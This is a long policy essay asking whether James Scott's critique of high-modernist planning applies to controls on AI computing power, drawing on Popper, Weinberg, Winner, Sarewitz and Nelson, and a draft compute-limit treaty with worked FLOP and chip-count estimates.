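# Does James Scott's critique of grand planning apply to controls on AI technology?

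## Scott's critique and the kinds of plan it covers

In *Seeing Like a State*, the American political scientist James C. Scott (1998) tried to explain why some of the largest state projects of the twentieth century, including collective farms, resettled villages and new capital cities, did so much harm to people whose lives the planners wanted to improve. He argued that the planners relied on simplified pictures of complicated things and had the power to make reality fit them. Some current proposals for managing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) instead target a physical input, the computer chips on which developers train the largest models. Defenders of such proposals can reply that a rule about chips leaves farms, towns and households alone, and so falls outside anything Scott wrote about. Testing that reply requires an account of his subjects, which include much besides villages and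 cities.

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts over weeks or months until the model performs well on the data it processes. This process, called a training run, uses many thousands of specialised chips linked together in a data centre, which do simple arithmetic in parallel far faster than ordinary processors can. "Compute" means the computing power used to train a model or to run it afterwards. A training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and the largest runs take more than 10^25. Frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general ability reached so far, have mostly come from very large runs. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest circuits.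 This makes the chips a technical chokepoint, an input that a technology cannot do without and that few suppliers control. A government that wants a say in who trains frontier models can therefore regulate a handful of firms and a product that can be counted, without having to monitor every programmer.

### Four conditions for a disaster

Scott originally set out to study why states so often try to settle nomads, hill farmers and other people who move about, and he concluded that officials wanted a population they could tax, conscript and keep from rebelling. This required legibility, which is the degree to which an authority can identify, count and compare what it wants to govern. *The Trouble with the View from Above*, Scott's short 2010 restatement for Cato Unbound, gives the example of a road between two Connecticut towns. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford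 call it the Durham Road, as do people in several other towns with their own roads to Durham. These names work for locals but not for an ambulance dispatcher, and state maps call the road Route 77. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers served the same purpose for tax collectors and recruiting officers.

Scott argues that four conditions together produce the worst disasters. Legibility belongs to the first, which he calls the administrative ordering of nature and society. This condition gives a state the capacity to intervene on a large scale. On its own, he considers it ordinary statecraft, equally useful for helping the poor and for rounding up minorities.

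The desire to do so comes from high modernism, his name for a strong, uncritical confidence that experts can redesign society and nature from above on scientific lines. Scott distinguishes it from science itself, describing it as a faith that borrowed science's prestige and had followers on both the left and the right. It could lead to useful reform where planners in parliamentary countries had to bargain with organised citizens. It became dangerous when an authoritarian state was willing to use its full coercive power to carry out the design, usually during war, revolution or economic collapse. The last condition is a civil society too weak to resist. Scott writes that a "full-fledged disaster" needs all four conditions.

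Most proposals for AI would not meet all four conditions. A chip control that an elected legislature passes and companies can challenge in court, for example, lacks the authoritarian state and the helpless public. But the four conditions mainly explain why the plans did so much harm, because they explain why nobody could stop the planners. As Scott himself says, they do not explain why the plans failed to work, which he treats as a separate question. His answer to that question does not depend on authoritarian rule, so it could still apply to AI proposals.

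### Why the plans did not work

Employees can bring a factory to a halt without walking out by following every regulation to the letter, which trade unions call working to rule. Scott recounts that workers at the equipment maker Caterpillar, during a long dispute, went back to the procedures the company's engineers had specified, knowing these were slower than the ones they had worked out for themselves. The tactic succeeds because no rulebook describes a whole job, and people fill the gaps with habits, shortcuts and improvisation. Scott argues that every formal scheme, whether for a farm, a city or an economy, likewise depends on informal practices that its rules leave out and could not create. If the planners suppress those practices or leave no room for them, the scheme fails even by its own standard.

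Scott calls the knowledge behind such practices metis, from the Greek term for the cunning of Odysseus. It means practical knowledge that comes only from experience in a particular setting. A ship's captain can cross an ocean on general principles of navigation, but near a large port hands over to a local pilot, who knows the sandbars, currents and traffic of that harbour and would be of little use in another. Scott also finds metis in modern work such as emergency medicine and the tuning of new jet engines, and he counts computer hacking as a recent form of it.

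Scott's main cases follow this pattern. The Soviet state forced through collectivisation between 1930 and 1934. Estimates of the deaths it caused range from three or four million to more than twenty million, and for the next half-century many crops yielded no more per hectare than they had in the 1920s. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999), a review of Scott's book, describes how the Tanzanian government moved five million farmers and their families into new villages between 1973 and 1976, often onto worse soil and far from their fields. Brazil built its capital, Brasília, with housing, work and recreation in separate districts, and it became workable only because an unplanned city grew up around it.

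Scott cites a study of two East German factories that shows the informal side most clearly. Each factory depended on two people of modest rank whose roles did not appear in the official organisation chart. One kept worn-out machinery going by improvising. The other drove around the country in a small car full of soap powder, wine and cosmetics, which he bartered for spare parts.

Scott's critique also covers planners who did not think of themselves as remaking society. In December 1928 a group of American farm specialists spent two weeks in a Chicago hotel room designing a wheat farm for the Soviet Union, including its layout, machinery, crop rotation and work schedule. They treated the job as a technical problem of soil, tractors and timing that would have the same solution anywhere. The farm, near Rostov-on-Don, covered 375,000 acres. It grew a lot of wheat in its early years but failed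 as a business, for reasons that Scott groups under "context", meaning the soils, weather, roads, politics and working habits of the place.

### A forest, a cornfield and a window

Scott opens the book with an example from forestry, which he offers as a model for the rest. His account, taken largely from the historian Henry Lowood, begins in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century, when officials feared a shortage of wood. They saw a forest mainly as a source of income for the crown, and so reduced it to one number, the revenue from the timber they could cut each year. That number left out the leaves that peasants fed to cattle, the fruit, the bark for medicines and tanning, the grazing and the hunting, along with nearly every plant and animal that could not be sold as timber.

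To measure the forest, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking side by side through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail of the matching colour. Each man had started with a known number of nails, so the ones left over showed how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians then used the geometry of the cone to calculate how much timber a standard tree (*Normalbaum*) of each size would contain, checked the results against real trees, and drew up tables. With the tables, a forester could estimate the yield of a whole forest from a desk.

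Until then the foresters had only described the woods, but now they began to change the woods to fit their tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. They came to favour Norway spruce because it was hardy and grew quickly. Crews with little training could look after the new forest by following a few rules, and timber merchants received logs of even size.

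The German method of forestry was also a great success for a long time. Yields rose, the decline in the wood supply reversed, and forestry schools in France, Britain and the United States taught it. One planting could take eighty years to mature, so the good results lasted for most of a century. Peasants felt the losses much sooner, since the spruce gave them no grazing, food or medicine.

The foresters' trouble began with the second planting. Growth slowed, and over two or three generations of pure spruce, production fell by 20 to 30 percent. The first trees had apparently lived on soil built up by the old mixed forest. With the dead wood and underbrush gone, along with many of the insects, birds and mammals that help make soil, the ground did not recover. Storms felled trees of the same age together, and pests that feed on spruce had it all around them. German foresters responded by putting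 up nesting boxes, reintroducing spiders and setting up ant colonies that schoolchildren tended. The results were mixed, and the foresters kept planting a single species.

The German forest case involved no revolution or forced labour, and officials were simplifying a natural system that they used for production. It still failed in the same way as the collective farm, because officials designed the system to fit a measure and depended on processes that the design had removed. So a plan does not need a social target to fail in the way Scott describes. It is less clear how far the case generalises. Scott himself calls it a parable, and DeLong fairly asks why he did not choose English farming of about the same period, where systematic experiment taught people which crop rotations and nutrients would sustain high yields. The German forest shows that a technical simplification can undermine itself,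 but not how often this happens.

In his chapter on industrial agriculture, Scott discusses simplifications that mostly did what their designers wanted, and he concedes their "extraordinary power" to raise yields. He focuses on what the designers left out. Just before a leaf blight struck American corn in 1970, farmers had planted 71 percent of the corn acreage with only six hybrids, and breeders had produced most hybrids from one line of genetic material. The fungus was probably centuries old, but the uniform crop was vulnerable to it in a way that the older, more varied corn had not been. Breeders found the remedy in a rare Mexican variety, one of the thousands that farmers with no scientific training had developed over generations.

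DDT is a sharper example because it succeeded at what researchers had tested. They had established which doses would kill mosquitoes and under what conditions, and malaria declined dramatically. But DDT also passed up the food chain and weakened birds' eggshells, and people discovered this only after they noticed that the songbirds outside their kitchen windows had gone. Scott allows in a note that the gain in health may have outweighed the damage. He objects that nobody was in a position to compare the two, because the experiments weren't designed to measure the damage.

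Hybrid seed had a different kind of side effect, meaning a consequence that its designers did not aim at. Farmers cannot usefully save seed from a hybrid crop, because the plants are either sterile or do not breed true, so they have to buy from the seed company every year. Scott concludes that many farming innovations which seemed "purely technical and hence neutral" created commercial and political monopolies and reduced farmers' independence. This is the part of the book that bears most directly on the defence that a control on chips is only a control on chips, because a technical measure can still move power from one group to another.

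A French tax shows another difficulty, which is that people may change the thing a rule measures. Under the Directory, the government of the late 1790s, France began to tax houses by their doors and windows, because bigger houses have more openings and an assessor could count them without going inside. But the tax gave people a reason to change the count, and peasants built and renovated with as few openings as they could. The treasury could recover the lost income by raising the rate, but nothing made up for the harm to people living in dark, airless rooms. Scott says the damage to rural health lasted more than a century; France abolished the tax only in 1917. The same thing can happen to any rule that relies on a convenient measure, such as a count of chips or of FLOP.

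### The limits Scott set

Some of Scott's remarks narrow the scope of his argument, and others widen it. In the Cato Unbound essay, for example, he writes that intervention in "society (or nature)", for whatever purpose, first requires somebody to make its object legible. In the book, he says that radically simplified designs for social life carry the same risks as those for natural environments, and he compares the single-species forest to the collective farm. He also applies the argument to large companies, which simplify as heavily as states do, though their simplifications have to be profitable. One of his examples is contract chicken farming, in which a corporation prescribes the shed, the feed and the timetable so exactly that one inspector with a checklist can supervise a hundred farms.

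Scott narrows his critique in other remarks. He denies that he is making a "blanket case" against planning, or even against high modernism. He objects to planning that shuts out local knowledge altogether. Public health programmes, social security, universal schooling and equality before the law all rest on state simplifications, and he would not give them up. Where a government is not both utopian and authoritarian, he says, people have to weigh the benefits of particular interventions against their drawbacks. For the great majority of policies, then, the book suggests what to look for but does not settle whether the policy is justified.

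Scott also advises planners to take small steps and watch the results of each before taking the next, prefer measures they can easily undo, leave room for surprises, and assume that people who join the project later will know how to improve it. In a footnote, he says planners could waive the preference for reversible measures if catastrophe seems imminent and quick decisions are essential. People who fear a catastrophe from AI could claim that exception for a drastic control, but they would then have to address another passage, in which Scott names emergencies as the conditions under which rulers seize exceptional powers.

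Scott is also fairly specific about where formal knowledge is enough. In the chapter on agriculture, he writes that explicit rules take people further when a situation is "cut-and-dried". In the chapter on metis he adds, following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, that technical knowledge best suits an activity with a single goal that people can measure and can state apart from the activity. Growing the most bushels at the least cost per acre is such a goal, unlike keeping a farming community in good health. He allows in his conclusion that fixed, hierarchical routines may be adequate, and in the short run perhaps the most efficient, where the purpose is narrow, simple and unchanging. He contrasts a clerk who repeats the same steps all day with Red Adair, whose team put out burning oil wells and met a new problem at every fire.

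A rule that keeps a certain chip from a certain buyer looks more like the clerk's work, while a policy meant to make AI development safe looks more like Adair's. The same control can fit either description, depending on the purpose its advocates give. A narrow, measurable goal also doesn't guarantee success, since the German foresters had one and still failed.

### The quarrel over Hayek

DeLong's main complaint is that economists had heard much of this before. From the 1920s onwards, Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, of the Austrian school of economics, argued against socialist planners that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among the people on the spot, and that no central board could gather it. DeLong, who calls himself a liberal Keynesian and not an Austrian, finds Scott's central points identical to theirs. He counts six references to Hayek in the index of Scott's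 book and none to Mises, and suspects that Scott avoided the Austrians for fear of sounding like a champion of free markets.

Scott saw the resemblance, but his introduction says that his charges against a certain kind of state do not support the unregulated markets of Hayek and Milton Friedman, because the same conclusions apply to market-driven standardisation. Later he adds that markets depend on law, trust and cooperation, which they cannot produce by themselves. DeLong considers the parallel between markets and planners "at best undemonstrated". He argues that shoppers bought the hard, bland tomatoes bred for picking machines because they were cheap, and that when a company tries to do without its workers' skill, rivals that value such skill take over its business.

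If DeLong is right, Scott's critique applies more strongly to governments than to firms, because a firm bears the losses from its bad simplifications and a ministry may not. One of Scott's cases supports DeLong. In 1918 an American named Thomas Campbell started a 95,000-acre wheat farm in Montana, run like a factory. Within a few years it had cost the financier J. P. Morgan a million dollars, and it never proved more efficient than a family farm. Competition does less to limit harm to outsiders, because prices leave out harms such as damage to groundwater. Scott quotes testimony to Congress in 1972 that large farms could keep the benefits of their size while passing the pollution, the waste and the decline of rural communities on to everyone else. DeLong's objection therefore holds for damage that a firm or its customers feel, but Scott's parallel still holds for damage to others.

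### Three meanings of "the critique applies"

People who say that Scott's critique applies to a plan can be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

They may mean that the plan has the features he describes. Officials pick out one measurable aspect of something complicated, make it legible and govern by it. Showing this is easy but proves little, because Route 77 and any census have the same features.

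Critics of a plan may mean that it will fail at its own aim. To show this, they have to name the informal or natural processes the plan depends on and explain how it would damage them, as the foresters damaged their soil. Showing that the plan resembles a famous failure is not enough, particularly since Scott chose his main cases because they had failed. The verdict also depends on when the plan is assessed and which aim it is judged against. After fifty years, the spruce plantations would have looked like a success. Collectivisation never produced the cheap and plentiful food that the Bolsheviks had promised, but for some sixty years it gave the Soviet state control over the grain and the people who grew it.

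Or they may mean that the plan will do serious harm elsewhere, whether or not it reaches its aim. DDT did such harm even though it killed the mosquitoes, and so did the French tax on windows even though the treasury could recover the revenue it lost. Evidence that a limit on compute would slow the training of frontier models does not answer this claim. That would take evidence about what a count of chips leaves out, such as the effects on the markets that supply chips, the researchers who use them and the states that cannot get them.

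## The argument that a technical target escapes the critique

A defender of chip controls can accept everything Scott wrote about spruce plantations and collective farms and still argue that his critique doesn't apply to a limit on compute. The version of that argument below is a reconstruction from claims that different people have made for different purposes.

1. Chips are already standard products that anyone can count, so an authority does not have to flatten any local order to make them legible.
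2. Few firms design and make them, so a control on chips governs few people.
3. A prohibition needs less knowledge than a design, because the authority only has to recognise what it forbids.
4. A limit leaves everything outside it alone.

If all four hold, a limit on compute lacks the features that made Scott's plans fail or do harm.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes the claims about counting and the small number of firms. It describes AI compute as detectable, quantifiable and produced by a very concentrated supply chain. It does not claim that controls on compute are therefore exempt from Scott's critique, and it warns that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, came close to claiming that a limit leaves everything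 else alone when he described American export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods abroad, as a "small yard" with a "high fence". The idea that a ban needs less knowledge than a design is older, and the philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known related argument.

### Popper's piecemeal engineer

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasted two ways of reforming a society. A utopian engineer starts from a picture of the ideal society and tries to rebuild everything to match it. A piecemeal engineer looks for the worst present evils and works on one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance or the arbitration courts. Popper preferred the piecemeal way partly because people find it easier to agree that a particular misery should end than to agree on what an ideal society would look like. Like Scott, he wanted reformers to go step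 by step and correct mistakes on the way, because someone who changes everything at once cannot tell which measure caused which result.

A limit on compute looks piecemeal in this sense. It is meant to prevent the training of models above a certain size, not to set out how people should live with AI. But Popper did not think a narrow target was enough. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he wrote that the two approaches differ less in scale than in caution and readiness for surprises. Some advocates want a limit because they think the first failure could be irreversible. A government cannot improve that kind of limit by watching it fail and trying again, but it can still learn from the side effects, provided the law allows changes.

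In a letter to Cato Unbound, the political theorist Jacob T. Levy quotes an earlier form of the warning from Adam Smith. Smith's "man of system" arranges people as a hand arranges chessmen, and forgets that in society every piece has a "principle of motion of its own". Chips appeal to regulators largely because they have no such principle, but the people who buy, rent, resell and program them do.

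### Weinberg's technological fix

The idea of easing a social problem with technology, without first changing people's behaviour, owes a great deal to Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government centre for nuclear research. According to Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, Weinberg coined the term "technological fix" for such measures in 1965. Johnston argues that Weinberg took the confidence of the politically marginal technocrats of the 1920s and 1930s and made it part of mainstream science policy. The argument that a technical target escapes Scott's critique therefore comes partly from ideas close to the high modernism he attacked, although that does not make it wrong.

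Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, first argued that a technical project needs far fewer decisions than solving a social problem does. A social problem exists because many people each act in ways that harm society, and solving it means persuading them all to change, for example by having fewer babies or driving more carefully. In a longer lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he pointed out that President Kennedy had decided almost alone to send a man to the moon. It was also easy to tell whether such a project had worked, because the rocket either reached orbit or blew up.

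Weinberg thought that mass production had eased poverty by making so many goods that even an unfair distribution left enough for everyone. He believed the hydrogen bomb had done more for peace than religious leaders had, because it left no rational alternative to peace. The intrauterine device made birth control depend less on willpower, because a woman had to agree to it only once instead of remembering a pill every day. He expected nuclear reactors to desalinate sea water so that Californians could keep their green lawns, and safer cars to protect drunk drivers whom campaigns had failed to reform.

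Apart from the bomb, these fixes give people what they want or make it easier to get. A limit on compute instead requires developers to forgo models they would like to build, for the sake of a wider benefit. Weinberg called such policies social engineering and said they worked through devices that were "usually legal". By his definition, a cap on training is social engineering that uses a technical measure. A chip that physically could not work in a large cluster would come closer to a technological fix, like the safer car. But a law would probably have to make manufacturers produce it, and Weinberg granted that putting a fix into effect takes social action.

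He also admitted that fixes tended to be incomplete and "metastable", meaning stable only until something disturbed them, and that they tended to replace one social problem with another. He thought the peace that rested on the hydrogen bomb could collapse because an aggressor still had such a large advantage. He concluded that technology would never replace social engineering but could buy time for it. Buying time is also the most defensible aim for a compute limit, though governments and researchers would still have to work out how to use that time.

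Weinberg considered birth control probably the most important of the new fixes. The device was supposed to spare the state the work of changing behaviour, but it too soon came with social measures. India was supplying five million devices a year in the hope of cutting annual births from 20 million to 13 million, and Weinberg repeated the view of some economists that there was an advantage in paying women a flat fee to accept one.

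Later critics were harsher. The historian Thomas Hughes, whom Johnston quotes, concluded from case studies that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix". According to a 2018 article in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, the philosopher Arne Naess objected that fixes protect existing interests, frame problems narrowly and underestimate side effects. These verdicts are too general to decide a particular case. Pielke observes in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* that eyeglasses are an uncontroversial technological fix, while nuclear power is a very controversial one. He recommends three rules for telling promising fixes from the rest.

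### Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules

The rules come from an article that Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson published in *Nature* in December 2008. They compared vaccination with the teaching of reading. Researchers have worked hard on both, but vaccines prevent disease reliably almost everywhere, while no method of teaching reading has won lasting acceptance, and there is no compelling evidence that results have improved over a century. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* lists the conditions they drew from the contrast. The technology should itself contain most of the causal link between the problem and its solution. People should be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. And research should build on an existing, standardised technical core. Sarewitz and Nelson were considering where research money would do the most good, not what to prohibit,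 but their reasons apply to prohibitions too.

According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, Sarewitz and Nelson stressed that vaccination succeeds in the United States despite a badly functioning health system, because the dose itself deals with almost all the variables that matter. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Vaccine Exception* explains that a mask's benefit, by contrast, depends on how people wear it, what it is made of and how close they stand to one another.

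A limit on training resembles the mask more than the vaccine. Limiting compute almost perfectly serves the aim of stopping very large training runs, but it is a less reliable way to stop dangerous models, because a model's abilities also depend on data and methods. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given ability with less compute, makes it less reliable over time. The limit also has no effect until somebody checks the data centres and acts on what they find.

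Hill reports that when Sarewitz and Nelson applied their ideas to climate change, they favoured research on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Such machines would remove the harmful substance itself, whatever people had burned, whereas a compute limit is more like rationing the fuel.

Whether anyone can judge the results also depends on the aim. An inspector with access to the records can check whether a training run exceeded 10^26 FLOP. But if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, a decade without one would look the same whether the limit had worked or the danger had never existed. Tests on models just below the limit would provide some indirect evidence, but nobody can compare the world with the limit to the same world without it, as vaccine researchers compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

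The limit holds up best where it relies on things that are already standardised. Chip factories, shipping records and export licences all exist, and officials can build on them step by step. Methods for confirming what a distant data centre has computed are much less mature.

A strong score on that rule cannot make up for a weak causal link, at least in the formal version that Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz propose in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*. Experts rate a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a function combines the three ratings into one. The function must not fall when a rating rises, must treat the rules as equally important, and must return 0 if any rating is 0. If one rating is 1, the result must depend only on the other two. Multiplying the three ratings meets these conditions, and the product is never higher than the lowest rating.

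Almudi and colleagues also show that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without a supporting body of theory or a standard core to build on. Almudi and colleagues therefore use the rules to screen out poor options. Judged this way, a compute limit passes as a way to restrict large training runs but looks doubtful as a way to make AI safe.

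### How a rule for machines reached their users

In the 2010 Cato Unbound exchange, Timothy B. Lee, a scholar of technology policy, applied Scott's ideas to a technical control, copy protection for films. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, gave film studios a legal veto over the design of devices that could play their content. To sell such a device, a manufacturer had to sign a licence that prescribed in great detail how the device would behave.

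Manufacturers had to sign the licence and viewers did not, but most DVD players would not let their owners fast-forward through commercials. Software for copying a film to a computer was illegal in the United States, although music fans had been copying their CDs to computers for over a decade. Firms that sold players that could copy films faced lawsuits. In return, Lee says, illicit copying became somewhat less convenient. The number of firms that receive an order is therefore a poor guide to how many people it affects.

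Lee's case also bears on the claim that a ban needs little knowledge. The studios wanted to forbid one thing, unauthorised copying. But a DVD player cannot detect why its owner wants a copy, so the designers tried to list every operation that owners would be allowed to perform and made the machines block the rest. The ban became a design that excluded any use the studios had not thought of or did not like.

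Chips raise a similar problem, because the same processor can train a language model or simulate the weather. Officials can tell these uses apart by asking the operators of large data centres what they are doing and checking the answers. A chip that enforced the limit by itself would need either a crude cut-off, which would also stop weather forecasters, or a list of permitted uses.

Copy protection governed a device in millions of living rooms, whereas a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a rule applies, can be set high enough to affect only the operators of very large data centres. A developer well below it might notice nothing. Lee's example shows that a rule about machines can reach their users, but how far a compute limit reaches depends on where officials set the threshold and how they enforce it.

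### Winner, Weinberg and the price of vigilance

In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", an essay in Daedalus' *Modern Technology* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished technologies that require a particular political arrangement from those that are only compatible with one. The atom bomb requires a closed, strictly hierarchical chain of command for as long as it exists, whatever kind of government owns it. Solar energy is an example of the second kind. Its advocates said it suited democracy because communities could understand and run small installations themselves, but they did not claim that solar panels needed democracy to work.

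Winner also distinguished the conditions inside a technical system from its effects on the society around it, and he worried that the conditions inside would spread to that society. His nuclear example concerns plutonium, which power companies could recycle as reactor fuel. Because terrorists or criminals might steal it, he expected background checks, covert surveillance, wiretapping and perhaps even emergency measures under martial law, and he thought these could affect ordinary citizens as well as nuclear workers. He cited a legal study by Russell Ayres, who wrote that once plutonium had gone missing, the case for "turning the country upside down" to find it would be overwhelming. In this example the safeguards threaten liberty, rather than the reactor, so the example applies directly to controls on technology.

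That prediction was too strong. France has recycled plutonium in its power stations since the 1980s without needing martial law. Winner acknowledged that nothing is "required" in an absolute sense. His more durable point is that once a dangerous system is running, people find it hard to argue against measures that seem necessary to protect it.

Weinberg was on the other side of the nuclear debate, but he made a similar concession. In a 1971 lecture, which *Science* published the next year as "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy", he called nuclear power a "Faustian bargain". Its builders offered society an almost inexhaustible source of energy, he said, and in return asked for constant vigilance and institutions that would last far longer than people were used to. He repeated the passage more than twenty years later in a sequel, published in Japanese as *社会制度と原子力(その2)* (1996). His desalination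 plan depended on cheap nuclear energy, so a fix meant to spare Californians any change of habit turned out to need a lasting change in the institutions around it.

A compute limit would also need vigilance, but how much depends on how many chips a dangerous training run takes. A thief could carry off enough plutonium for a bomb, whereas a frontier training run takes a building full of chips that can use as much electricity as a town. While that remains true, inspectors can concentrate on a modest number of large sites, and many kinds of government could run such a system without becoming more intrusive elsewhere. If algorithmic progress lets a small cluster do the same work, a government would have to watch many more people to keep the limit effective, which is the sort of surveillance that Winner feared.

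### Which premises survive

The claim that chips are standard and countable is the only part of the argument that holds as stated. Manufacturers standardised chips to sell them, and counting them does not destroy a village or a dialect. But a count at the factory does not show who is using the chips three years later, or for what. Lee made a similar point about the internet, where addresses identify every computer but do not prove who is using it. He argued that standards people adopt for their own purposes tend to be less useful for coercive control. An authority concerned with training runs must also make the work inside data centres legible, and that work may have its own local order.

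The claim about prohibitions holds in a weaker form. Writing a ban on large training runs takes less knowledge than designing a wheat farm. But enforcing the ban requires knowing what people might do instead, and they have a strong incentive to keep finding new alternatives.

The remaining claims are that a control on chips governs few people and leaves everything else alone. Both are true of a narrow rule as written, but whether they hold in practice depends on how the rule is enforced and whether people find substitutes. Scott described this problem in his reply to the Cato Unbound commentators, using the early Malay states as an example. Bands of pirates fought to control a choke point on a river or strait so they could plunder the passing trade. The winners soon learned to limit what they took, because merchants would otherwise find another route or stop coming. The most successful bands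 absorbed their neighbours and grew into small states.

A chokepoint gives a government power only while developers have no good way around it. If they can replace the chips they cannot get with other chips, rented machines or better methods, the government has to either accept a limit that no longer constrains them or extend it to the substitutes.

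## How a limit on AI computing power works

To enforce a limit on computing power, officials have to choose what to count, set a threshold, find existing chips, register new ones, monitor their use, and respond to violations. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty that covers all these steps. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They fear that AI much smarter than humans would cause human extinction if developers built it before learning how to control it. They describe the draft's numbers as guesses, and no government has adopted it.

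The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip released in 2022, would have to keep it in a facility open to inspectors. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the system. Those two countries would be the first members of the coalition's Executive Council, which would oversee a technical body.

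### Choosing what to count

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do. They settle for limiting compute because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training a model, but nobody can confidently predict its abilities that early.

That estimate usually follows one of two methods, which the European Commission (2025) calls hardware-based and architecture-based in guidelines for its own thresholds. A hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. An architecture-based estimate starts from the model's design. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion parameters for each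 token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together, and then by six, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the draft would have banned that training run.

The developer supplies the figures for both the European and the American compute thresholds. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither set of thresholds came with an independent technical way to check them.

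The total also depends on definitions. Chips work faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers, and one 8-bit operation might count as only half of a 16-bit one. The draft counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that developers cannot halve their total by switching to shorter numbers. It counts fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, but not prompting or other methods that improve a finished model's results without changing its parameters.

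### Setting the threshold

Officials would ideally set the threshold just below the size at which training becomes dangerous, but nobody knows what that size is. Scher and colleagues therefore put the ban slightly below the size of recent leading models, partly to leave room for better training methods. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models under the draft, but could not add more than 10^23 FLOP of training to any of them.

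The technical body would test models from the monitored range to see whether smaller runs were producing more capable systems. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. If a threshold is too low, the ban would stop harmless work. If it is too high, someone could train a dangerous model, and tests on finished models would reveal the error only after that model existed.

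A developer planning a run in the monitored range would have to show the technical body all its training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an official list. The director could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP.

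Something similar happened with DVD players, where a ban on unauthorised copying turned into a list of permitted operations. Officials use the FLOP count to choose which runs to look at, but they then have to judge methods and purposes. An approved list also shuts out techniques that nobody has thought of yet. Scher and colleagues consider that an advantage, because a new technique might make a small run dangerous.

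### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 performs about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations per second at top speed. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they reach half of that speed. Sixteen of them then perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, about four years. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast.

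Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. In two weeks, their owner could use them to complete a run that requires official approval, in a building that no inspector ever visits. The owner would still have a duty to report the run, but officials would depend on the owner's honesty or a tip from somebody else. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. The ban at 10^24 is much harder to evade this way, because the run would take four years and few people would wait that long for something a large data centre could finish in hours.

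The same arithmetic shows who has to be watched at other thresholds. One H100 running at half speed performs about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. The costs below are for the chips alone, at the 2025 price.

| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Approximate cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | $90,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 26 | $800,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 260 | $8 million |
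| 10^25 FLOP | 2,600 | $80 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 26,000 | $800 million |

A limit at 10^26 operations affects a few very rich companies and the owners of the data centres they rent. A limit at 10^24 would also affect many universities and start-ups, which could afford to buy the equipment for a run of that size, or to rent it for three months at much less than the purchase price. Better training methods could make smaller runs dangerous, which would push officials towards the lower limits in the upper rows of the table.

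Someone might also try to avoid inspection by splitting 260 chips among seventeen small sites. The draft treats chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by a fast connection or work together on one task. It also restricts research into training methods, including methods for training across scattered sites.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

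In the conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues reject the simpler option of registering only new chips and waiting for the old ones to wear out. They argue that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, even if those chips become a small share of the world's total.

Smaller clusters are harder to find. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and satellites can see its power lines and cooling equipment. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. At that size the authorities would need owners' declarations, sales records, undercover operations and informers, and would depend on what technicians, dealers and repair shops know. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already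 taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

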